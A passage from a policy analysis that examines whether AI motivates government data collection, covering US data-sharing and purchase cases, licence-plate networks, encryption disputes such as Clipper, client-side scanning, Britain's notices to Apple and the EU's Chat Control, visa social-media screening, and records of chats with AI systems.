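The government also holds a lot of data about Americans that it never had to buy. On 20 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, let agencies share and consolidate those records, and remove within 30 days internal guidance that impeded this. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, and its text does not mention AI.

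A president cannot repeal a privacy statute by order, and this order applied only as far as the law allowed. What happened to each dataset therefore depended on which statute protected it.

Tax records have strong legal protection. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that ICE could ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of certain immigrants. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned about 47,000 matches, fewer than 4%. In November 2025 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the arrangement after finding that the IRS had broken the tax-privacy law, which allows such disclosures for criminal investigations only under strict conditions.

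Health records were easier to share. In mid-2025 the health department gave ICE access to data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health programme that covers about 79 million people with low incomes. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, blocked the transfer for the states that had sued. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details, such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information.

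Homeland Security also expanded SAVE, a system officials had long used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. The department connected SAVE to Social Security records and let state officials submit long lists of people at once, including voter rolls.

Supporters of merging reasonably point out that separate databases let people claim benefits twice or in a dead person's name, and that a citizen may have to prove the same fact to several agencies. Critics answer that people gave these details to get medical treatment or pay tax, and that some will avoid both if immigration officers get the data. Merging can also attach one person's details to another person's name. If a system wrongly matched one Medicaid enrollee in a thousand, this would happen to 79,000 people.

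None of these transfers required AI, because each was a lookup by name, address or number. Immigration policy explains both the choice of datasets and the timing. ICE was already using FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial databases. Just Security describes the tool as matching shared identifiers. But language models do make a merged database more valuable, especially if it contains free text such as case notes. A request for such notes, or for permission to train models on the records, would be better evidence of an AI motive than a request for addresses.

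### Licence-plate networks

Local police can search data that no federal agency has merged or bought. Flock Safety, a private company, sells cameras that read license plates to police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. Police departments that are customers can choose to search one another's cameras, so a small department can look for a car across the country.

In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run thousands of searches related to immigration enforcement, although ICE had no contract with Flock. It also reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety, but records that came out later showed that the office had opened a death investigation. Flock ended its trial programmes with federal agencies that August, after complaints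 from states whose laws restrict this kind of data sharing.

Police defend the network as a quick way to find stolen cars, missing children and suspects who cross a county line. Those benefits are real, but they do not require giving every officer access to every camera for any reason the officer enters.

Software has read number plates for decades, so the cameras do not reflect recent advances. In the Texas case, an officer typed in a plate, and the harm came from the size of the network. Flock has since let police search in ordinary language, for instance for a pickup with a ladder on its roof, without knowing the plate. This is a familiar problem for rules that depend on the search term, because a rule requiring a reason to search for a particular plate does not obviously cover a description that fits hundreds of cars.

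Across these programmes, the public evidence that AI is a motive is strongest for the Pentagon's contracts and weak elsewhere.

| Development | Main documented reason | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of commercial data | Useful records on sale without a warrant | Raises their value, but buying began earlier |
| ODNI's data portal | Too many sellers and duplicate purchases | Not shown to be a motive |
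| "Any lawful use" contracts | Military control over its suppliers | The subject of the dispute |
| Order against information silos | Fraud and waste | Not mentioned |
| Tax and Medicaid transfers | Immigration enforcement | Not needed |
| Licence-plate searches | Ordinary policing, then immigration | A tool for reading plates and, recently, for searching |

American agencies have not said that they want data for models, which is some evidence that this is not why they are buying or merging it. The British services openly gave that reason when they asked Parliament for looser rules. However, officials do not always state their reasons, and a security agency has little to gain from announcing this one.

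### Bills on data purchases

Congress has come close once to barring federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would impose this ban, passed the House of Representatives in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which has sponsors in both parties, contains similar limits and was still pending in the summer of 2026.

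A ban of this kind would restore the warrant requirement for the most revealing data, but its effect would depend on its wording. Under ODNI's definitions, an agency "collects" data that it stores and "accesses" data that it views on a broker's system under a licence, so agencies could easily avoid a law that covered only collection. A ban on purchases would not affect the merged federal databases, because the government already owns those records.

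More modest changes are more likely to pass because they give agencies something they want. H.R. 5167, an intelligence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require defence intelligence agencies to avoid buying the same commercial data twice. This would save money and give officials a clearer list of the data they hold, but it would not restrict what agencies can buy.

Reformers' best opportunity is probably the renewal of Section 702, because the security agencies need that law and its critics can ask for limits on purchases in return. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

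## Checking policy on encryption

When an agency buys data or merges databases, it gets records that somebody can already read. But a company that carries end-to-end encrypted messages has no key to hand over. AI makes those messages more valuable to an agency, since a model could read all of them if they were decrypted, but it also offers other ways to learn some of what they contain.

### Why AI pushes both ways

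Suppose an agency intercepts a million readable messages a day and its staff have time to read 10,000. If half the senders switch to encryption, the staff can still read 10,000 of the remaining 500,000, though they will miss some important messages. If the agency uses AI to analyze every readable message, the same switch means it analyzes 500,000 fewer a day. Encryption therefore limits bulk collection more when AI does the reading. AI makes less difference to a detective with a warrant for one suspect's phone, because a person can usually read most of those messages.

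Metadata and inference can partly substitute for the content of encrypted messages. Most encrypted services still have data on who contacted whom, and an agency can combine that with purchased location data or with what a model infers from public posts. These sources can show who belongs to a group and where its members meet, but rarely what they said. They are no substitute when the content is itself the crime, as with images of child sexual abuse. This may be one reason child protection has become the main argument for scanning messages.

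Hacking comes closer to replacing mandated access. A phone has to decrypt a message before its owner can read it, so an investigator who controls the phone can read it too. Taking control requires finding a flaw in the phone's software and developing a working method of exploiting it, and both used to take scarce experts a long time.

In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. A review by Epoch AI that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Once a company repairs a flaw, the police can no longer use it on updated phones. AI may therefore make old, unpatched phones easier to hack and up-to-date ones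 harder.

Hacking is also difficult to do in bulk. If breaking into a phone cost $10,000, an agency could hack 1,000 suspects for $10 million, but hacking 50 million people would cost $500 billion. Even at $100 each, it would cost $5 billion, and somebody would probably notice the attack and fix the flaw. Cheaper hacking should therefore make agencies that pursue named suspects push less for mandated access, but it should do little to satisfy an agency that wants to read everyone's messages.

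### Demands for access before AI

Governments demanded access to encrypted communications long before software could interpret them. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an algorithm designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police authorized to conduct a wiretap could obtain both halves.

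In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's strong encryption without giving police the key. Each call carried a data field identifying which key police needed to request, protected by a 16-bit checksum. A random forgery of the field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

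In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. The companies need not decrypt a customer's messages if they hold no key. Thirty years later, Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies in the "Salt Typhoon" attack and reportedly reached the systems used for those wiretaps. Opponents of mandated access often cite that breach.

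The United States also treated strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a government to try them all. The United States lifted most of these controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the weak encryption designed for export.

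American courts authorised little more than a thousand wiretaps a year in the mid-1990s, and people listened to the calls. The spread of digital phones and encryption was enough to prompt these policies, so a similar demand today is weak evidence that a state wants data for AI analysis.

By 2011 FBI officials were warning that they were "going dark", meaning that they had legal authority to intercept messages but increasingly lacked the technical ability. Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad replied that year, in *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'*, that location data, records of people's contacts and vast new databases more than made up for what encryption hid. AI strengthens their argument by making those records more useful. But having more data overall doesn't help a detective whose case depends on one locked phone.

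Two later episodes support the sceptics of "going dark". In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, then dropped the case after an outside party hacked the phone. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated how many phones it could not unlock. It had cited nearly 7,800, but *The Washington Post* reported that the correct figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

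### How client-side scanning works

Client-side scanning avoids the need for a key by checking content while it is still readable on the user's phone. A typical design for images has five steps:

1. The provider installs a list of digital fingerprints, or a trained model, on the phone as part of an app or the operating system.
2. When the user chooses a picture to send, the software checks it before encrypting it.
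3. If it finds nothing, it encrypts and sends the picture as usual.
4. If it finds a match, or the model's score exceeds a threshold, it blocks the picture or sends a report to the provider.
5. A reviewer looks at the reported picture and decides whether to pass it to the authorities.

The fingerprint method, known as hash matching, finds copies of images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. Vera Wilde writes in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that the American clearing house for abuse reports has shared over nine million fingerprints. A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, or whether a conversation looks like grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Matching can't find pictures of a new victim until somebody has identified those pictures, so child-protection groups want both methods.

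Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, argued in a 2022 paper that providers could use client-side scanning safely in many situations. *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by cryptographers, argued that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. A September 2025 letter from scientists, quoted in Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, said that on-device detection, however it is built, "inherently undermines" end-to-end encryption.

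Both sides agree that the encryption itself can stay mathematically intact, but they disagree about who controls what the phone scans for. Better AI strengthens the objection to scanning. Extending a fingerprint system to political material requires someone to add particular images to the list, whereas with a general-purpose model, changing the instructions might be enough.

### How better classifiers make a mandate possible

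A legislature cannot sensibly order companies to find unknown abuse images if no tool can find them. Suppose users of a large messaging service send a billion images a day, of which 1,000 are unknown abuse images, and a classifier finds 900 of them. If each reviewer works eight hours a day and spends ten seconds on each flagged image, the number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on the classifier's false-positive rate.

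| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 1 in 56,000 | 17,400 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 350 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 47% | 1 |

The first rate is realistic for some existing tools. Wilde reports that research classifiers at a German cybercrime prosecution unit wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of images. Their developers had tuned them to miss as little as possible in material police had already seized, so a messaging company would choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses in order to wrongly flag fewer images.

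Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would turn an impossible order into one a large company could afford. But strangers would still look at a million innocent private pictures every day, including family photographs of children. This loss of privacy is a better argument against such a mandate than the workload, because cheaper or faster review would not prevent it.

Wilde goes further and argues that nobody can establish the accuracy of a search for unknown material, even in principle. This claim seems too strong for false alarms, which reviewers can count by checking what the system flags. The claim is more convincing for missed images, because nobody knows how many there were.

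A correct flag can also lead to an innocent person. In 2024 the same German unit declined to open about 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked people's social media accounts to post abuse material. The detectors had identified the images correctly, so a better classifier would still have flagged those people's accounts.

Researchers disagree about known images too. A letter that had 594 signatories on 1 December 2026 described fingerprint matching as "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Attackers could design harmless pictures that trigger false matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, which answered an earlier letter, compared this risk to false alarms at fire departments and pointed out that such tools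 had helped the centre remove millions of images and videos from the internet. That record is good evidence that matching is useful, but weaker evidence for running classifiers on private messages.

### Britain's notices to Apple

Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to supply data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature conflicts with this duty. It keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even when it receives a lawful request.

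Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 after receiving a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). American officials objected, and in August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The *Financial Times* then reported a new order issued that September. Britain had limited its demand to British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

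The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government wanted neither to confirm nor to deny that a notice existed, but the three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), listed years of press reports and public statements about it. On 19 November they confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear arguments on that in the first half of 2027.

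After the ruling, a government spokesperson compared the online world to a home, a parcel or a car, all of which police can search with a judge's approval. The spokesperson also said that the government never has direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. Cryptographers reply that a key Apple holds for British police is also a target for hackers and hostile states. Unlike a key to one house, a flaw in Apple's key storage could expose millions of accounts.

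The 2024 amendments to the act also help the government resist new encryption. Companies that receive a notification requirement must tell the home secretary before making relevant changes, and they may not make changes while the government reviews a disputed notice. The Internet Society's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Consultation Response to the Home Office* (2025) warns that the government could use these powers to stop a service from adding encryption at all. It mentions machine learning only when discussing bulk personal datasets.

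The government's statement does not mention AI either. British officials did cite machine learning when discussing bulk personal datasets, so its absence here is modest evidence that the Apple notices are about keeping access they already had.

### The European Union's child-abuse regulation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order providers to search for child sexual abuse images, both known and new, and for grooming, including on encrypted services. Critics call it "Chat Control". Governments could not agree on compulsory searches, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the member states' negotiations in the Council, said it would drop the searches from the proposal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, welcomed the legal certainty that a permanent voluntary scheme would bring but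 warned that voluntary detection alone would not be enough.

Voluntary scanning needs an exception from European privacy law. That exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, and a new interim regulation of 24 July restored it until 3 April 2028. Hungary cast the only vote against the regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026).

The interim regulation excludes "communications to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning checks a message just before the phone encrypts it. France voted for the regulation but called the exclusion "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

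This regulation's introductory text, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), lists tools that providers might use, including hash matching for images and "classifiers and artificial intelligence" for text and traffic data. Providers should keep errors as low as the state of the art allows and publish their error rates. As classifiers improve, providers can therefore justify using them on more material without a change in the law.

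Under the same text, scanning tools should look for patterns that suggest abuse and should not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation. Language models fit this limit badly, because a model that can summarise a chat can deduce its substance. Introductory text only guides how courts read a regulation, so judges may have to decide whether the problem is the ability itself or only its use.

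The permanent regulation is unfinished. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from it, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), which draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let providers search unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would allow searches only for known images, and only of particular users with a judge's prior approval.

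Compromise is difficult because some governments oppose orders against specific users while others oppose indiscriminate scanning, as shown by the presidency's note on the September talks, summarised in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). In late November, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the Council was apparently considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team. The next negotiating session is set for 8 December 2026.

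The dispute over new images and grooming is partly about AI, because searching for either on a large scale requires a classifier. But it now concerns messages that providers can already read. Negotiators have moved away from compulsory access to encrypted messages during the same four years in which AI improved greatly.

### The Commission's encryption roadmap

The European Commission is separately looking for lawful ways for police to access encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Its June 2025 plan on police access to data promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026. France expected the expert group advising on the roadmap to finish in November 2026. TechRadar titled its article on the wider ambition *The EU wants to decrypt your private data by 2030*.

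Police argue that criminals increasingly use encrypted devices and services, and that investigators cannot obtain evidence even with a court's permission. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quoted a member of Europe's incident-response community who compared the roadmap to one for developing "a square that is also round". The digital rights group EFF joined more than 80 organisations, companies and experts in a letter against the roadmap, and maintains that no form of access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security.

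The June 2025 plan also covers AI tools for police. In it, the European Commission makes the familiar complaint that authorities lack enough staff to filter and analyse the data they seize. Decryption would give police access to data, and AI would help them read it. This doesn't make AI the reason for seeking decryption, but the better police can analyse data with AI, the more they would lose by being unable to decrypt it.

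### India's demand for the first sender

India asks for metadata instead of content. Rule 4(2) of its 2021 information technology rules requires large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. According to anoni.net, the orders may cover only serious offences and are not allowed if a less intrusive method would work.

The government argues that it can trace the source of a dangerous rumour or an abuse video without reading anyone's messages. WhatsApp challenged the rule in court in 2021, arguing that a service would have to keep a traceable record of every message because nobody can know in advance which one an official will ask about. The rule came before today's language models, and concern about viral rumours and mob violence is enough to explain it. But a permanent record of who started each message would be much more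 useful to an agency that could analyse the whole record.

### Telling AI's influence from encryption's

A demand for access is compatible with either explanation, so the details of the demand matter more than its existence.

| Evidence | Expected if encryption is the cause | Expected if AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages the state wants | Named suspects' | Everyone's, or a large sample |
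| Timing | Soon after a service adds encryption | After an agency gets better analytic tools, with no change in encryption |
| Unencrypted services | Little change in demand | More demand for their content too |
| Effect of cheaper hacking | Less pressure for a mandate | Continued pressure, because hacking does not scale |

The Apple notices fit the first explanation better. Apple introduced the feature in Britain in early 2023, and the government's public case is about accessing criminals' data with a judge's approval. This conclusion is tentative because the notices are secret, and the public case would leave out any classified purpose.

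The push in Europe to search unencrypted messages for new child abuse images and grooming fits the AI explanation better, at least for how widely providers may search, though the motive is still to stop child abuse. The strongest evidence that AI was driving encryption policy would be a proposal to keep all messages readable so that an agency could run its own models on them, especially if that agency could already hack its suspects' phones. None of the British, European or Indian measures has this as a stated aim.

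## Checking what platforms and travellers must hand over

A government that cannot decrypt private messages can still demand people's social media posts, their conversations with AI systems or the identity of an anonymous account's owner. Companies hold most of this in readable form. The law and public opposition limit such demands, and until recently the time officers needed to read the results limited them too.

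### Why a state might ask everyone

About 14.5 million people a year apply to visit the United States without a visa. Suppose each has written 2,000 posts in five years, at 50 tokens a post, and uploaded 500 photographs, at 1,120 tokens each. At Google's August 2026 price of $0.30 per million input tokens, a model could process one applicant's accounts for about 20 cents and everyone's for about $2.9 million a year. Officers spending 15 minutes on each applicant would need 3.6 million hours a year, or about 2,000 full-time staff, and would see only a fraction of the material.

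An agency that relies on human readers therefore has little use for everyone's accounts. With a model, officers need to look only at the accounts it flags. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of applicants, about 20 officers could check those 145,000 people at 15 minutes each. The agency could easily afford those officers, but a wrongly flagged traveller might still miss a trip.

Requiring applicants to list their accounts also spares the agency the expense and errors of re-identification, because applicants themselves link their names to their usernames. Someone with a reason to hide an account will probably leave it out, so the method works best on honest people. Officials can reply that a false answer gives them grounds to refuse or remove that person later.

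### AI and the student visa cases

*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (Axios, March 2025) reported that the State Department was starting an effort called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Unnamed officials told Axios that the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. One said it would be negligent to ignore public information, and that AI put the government in a position "very different from where we were technologically decades ago". Axios gave no details of the tool or its error rate.

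Evidence from a trial in July 2025 suggests that officials found many of their targets by simpler means than AI. A "Tiger Team" at the Department of Homeland Security relied mainly on lists from Canary Mission, a private pro-Israel group whose website catalogues people it accuses of anti-Israel speech. The team compiled around 200 reports from a list of 5,000 people, according to the Knight Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come*. The institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, worked on the case against the government. Its account does not rule out AI elsewhere in the programme, but Canary Mission had already done the kind of searching that AI would make easier.

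The Knight Institute reports that in January 2026 the trial judge declared the policy of deporting people for such speech unconstitutional, and that an appeals court then suspended part of his order. A separate lawsuit concerns the surveillance itself. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the labour unions UAW, CWA and AFT allege that the government's systems can process the online activity of all 55 million US visa holders. They also cite an NBC News report that Homeland Security was using such tools on the histories of about 1.5 million foreign students.

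These are allegations, but the unions also quote a purchasing document in which the immigration agency ICE wrote that one supplier's tools could extract intelligence in ways that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". ICE was justifying a purchase without competing bids, so it had a reason to praise the product. On 1 October 2026 a federal judge in New York let the case proceed, according to EFF (2026), which represents the unions.

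### The instruction to make profiles public

The official rules for visa applicants contain much less about AI. On 18 June 2025 the State Department sent its consulates a cable telling them to review the entire online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and to ask applicants to set all their accounts to "public". Officers could treat a private account as a possible sign of evasiveness. Immigration lawyers circulated a transcription of the cable, *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025). The transcription's number, date and title match a document listed in the Knight Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*.

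The department based the policy on two executive orders from January 2025. One of them, Executive Order 14161, aims to keep out foreigners with "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture or government. Officers still need a ground in immigration law to refuse a visa. One ground is that the applicant has not credibly shown that they will keep to the visa's terms. Another is a finding by the secretary of state that the person's entry would harm foreign policy.

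The cable does not mention AI. The officer who interviewed the applicant was to do the search personally, take screenshots of anything relevant and work without quotas. The State Department accepted that consulates might have to schedule fewer appointments as a result, which suggests that it did not expect software to do the reading. However, any agency could also use software to read the accounts that are public for the officer.

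The State Department has since extended the instruction to many other visas. Its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) applied it to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants from 15 December 2025. Its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added fiancés, religious workers, trafficking victims and several other groups from 30 March. In September the department added professionals covered by the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, as well as foreign journalists, from 1 October.

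### The proposal for visa-waiver visitors

Visitors from 42 countries can make short trips to the United States without a visa if they first get an online permit called ESTA. The form has an optional question about social media. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice dated 10 December 2025, that applicants would have to provide their social media from the last five years, citing Executive Order 14161.

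CBP also planned to add other data "when feasible", including:

- phone numbers from the last five years and email addresses from the last ten
- the names, birthplaces and phone numbers of close relatives
- metadata from photographs that applicants submit
- face, fingerprint, iris and DNA data

An agency cannot add a compulsory question to such a form on its own. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it normally publishes two notices for comment, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then decides whether the information has enough practical use. *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (van der Velde, 2026) found from official records that CBP had not published the second notice by 3 December 2026 and that the question was still optional. AIP's *ESTA Social Media Screening* (2026) had said the requirement might start in mid-2026.

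| People | What they must do | Applicants a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants | List their social media accounts | Nearly 15 million | In force since 2019 |
| Applicants for the listed temporary visas | Make their profiles public | No official total | In force, last extended on 1 October 2026 |
| Applicants on certain immigration forms | List their accounts | No current total | Approved in February 2026 |
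| Visa-waiver visitors | List five years of social media | 14.5 million | Proposed |

OMB has changed its position on these questions more than once. It approved the rule for visa applicants in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, according to Just Security's *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* (2026). In April 2021, under Joe Biden, it rejected a Homeland Security plan, finding that the department had "not adequately demonstrated the practical utility" of the information. The Knight Institute's *A Promising First Step Towards Curtailing Social Media Surveillance* estimates that the plan would have covered about 30 million applicants a year. In 2023 OMB also made CBP keep the ESTA question optional. But in February 2026 it approved a nearly identical version of the 2021 plan for immigration forms, without public explanation.

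These decisions follow changes of president much more closely than advances in AI. CBP also wanted to make the ESTA question compulsory under Biden, and gave notice of this in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. OMB's answer depended on who was president.

AI may still affect what CBP does with the answers. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 includes a CBP tool, already in use, for "quickly analyzing vast amounts of open-source and social media data". An officer reviews its results, which CBP says are never the sole basis for a decision. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* names one such product, Fivecast ONYX, which collects public posts in near real time and sorts them for signs of risk.

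The value of this screening is uncertain. Officials argue that removing someone who has already entered is slow and expensive, so careful checks should come first. But Just Security cites an email in which an official in the intelligence director's office acknowledged that social media identifiers "add no value" to visa screening. Better analysis could have made that judgement out of date, but the government has published no evidence of this. Critics also object that screening leads people to delete posts and avoid political discussions, which also affects the Americans they talk to.

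In May 2026 a CBP official described a narrower plan for ESTA that was "not focused on everyone", in which the amount a visitor had to disclose would depend on their other answers. The travel industry's warning is a more likely reason for this retreat than the cost of reading the disclosures, because AI models make it cheap to screen everyone. According to van der Velde, the World Travel & Tourism Council estimated that the original plan could reduce visitor spending by up to $15.7 billion in the Council's high-impact scenario.

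### Records of conversations with AI systems

People tell AI systems about illnesses, legal trouble and plans that they would not post in public. These chats often reveal more than search records because they include the person's reason for asking. A detective would need days to read a long chat history, but an AI model could summarise it in minutes.

Companies' retention periods differ widely. Under their late 2025 policies, OpenAI kept a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, and then normally erased it within 30 days. Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default but could keep chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years. Anthropic extended its limit from 30 days to five years for users who let it train models on their chats. It did so for commercial reasons, but the change also lengthened the history that police could request.

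A court can override these periods. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright lawsuit. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. No security agency had asked for this, but OpenAI had spent over four months accumulating records that a prosecutor with a warrant might have used.

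Government requests for user data were still rare at that time. OpenAI reported 71 in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information on 132 accounts. In October 2025 *Forbes* described what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts. Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify a child abuse suspect who had told an undercover agent about two of the prompts. A judge had approved this targeted search, which did not depend on any new ability to analyse chats in bulk.

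The number of reports OpenAI itself sends has grown much faster. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to look for it. OpenAI made 947 such reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. More users, image uploads and greater capacity to review material all contributed to the increase, so it does not mean that abuse grew 79-fold.

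Threats of violence are a harder case. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers might refer a user to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious harm to others. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian ministers demanded changes, and the company promised to refer more cases to the police.

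A legal duty to report dangerous users would be a natural next step after such a trigger event. Supporters could argue that a warning might save lives. But people who joke, write fiction or describe their own despair would cause many false alarms, and some would stop asking for help. AI would be essential to the duty, because no company could pay people to read every chat. The company's model would screen the chats and pass on only the flags, so the state would not need to hold the chats.

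### Age and identity checks

Age checks create new records. Since July 2025, Britain has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" checks, such as matching a face to an identity document. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in June 2025. In December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to keep out children under 16, and platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks.

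Child safety explains age-check laws better than a desire for data to analyse. Australia's law requires platforms to destroy information they collect for an age check once they have used it, and forbids them from making a government identity document the only option. A state that wanted a searchable register would make platforms keep the information and insist on identity documents. AI has helped these laws by making it possible to estimate age from a selfie or from how someone uses an account. Without these tools, the laws would have had to require far more adults to show documents.

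The data can still cause harm. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for age-related appeals. A check that links a legal name to an account also makes a later government demand more useful, because the company would otherwise have only an email address. An analyst should therefore find out whether the rules let a company keep the result and link it to an account. Under China's national internet identity system, in operation since July 2025, platforms can receive less personal information, but the police ministry runs the service that confirms each user's identity. Registration was officially voluntary when the system began.

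### Subpoenas to platforms

American agencies can already demand an account holder's identity without going to a judge first, by issuing an administrative subpoena. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Agencies can generally use these subpoenas to get a subscriber's name, contact details and connection records from an online service, but not the contents of messages.

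*The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of these subpoenas in recent months to identify accounts that criticised ICE or tracked its agents. Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of them. The department cited its officers' safety, while civil liberties groups argued that it was unmasking lawful critics. The department withdrew several subpoenas after users challenged them in court. The companies' practice of warning users first was an important safeguard, because users can't contest a subpoena they don't know about.

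Someone at the department still had to choose each account, and the subpoenas did not require AI. A model that can find every critical account would lengthen the list of possible targets. The number of subpoenas might then rise without any change in the law, so companies' half-yearly transparency reports are worth following.

### Access for researchers and closed platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms since October 2025, to study risks such as disinformation or harm to children. They must explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and a national regulator decides whether to grant access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

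Platforms have restricted automated access. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, Reddit began charging heavy users of its own interface that year, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. Reddit sells its data to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stop others from copying posts for free.

These restrictions affect academics more than governments. A university cannot issue a subpoena or tell visa applicants to make their profiles public, and it may not be able to afford a commercial monitoring service. UAW, CWA and AFT cite a *Forbes* report that ICE spent millions of dollars on social media monitoring technology that Facebook had banned. If researchers lose access while agencies keep theirs, it will be harder for outsiders to test whether the government's screening identifies real threats.

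## Checking what states stop others from collecting

When an agency learns how much AI can reveal from bulk data about foreigners, it also learns what a rival could discover from similar data about its own country's people. A government may therefore collect more of this data itself while trying to stop others from getting the same kind of records.

The records can be very cheap. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and bought from American brokers data on nearly 30,000 US service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives. The data included home addresses, health conditions and religion. The researchers paid 12 to 32 cents a record. At the top price, the whole purchase would have cost about $11,200.

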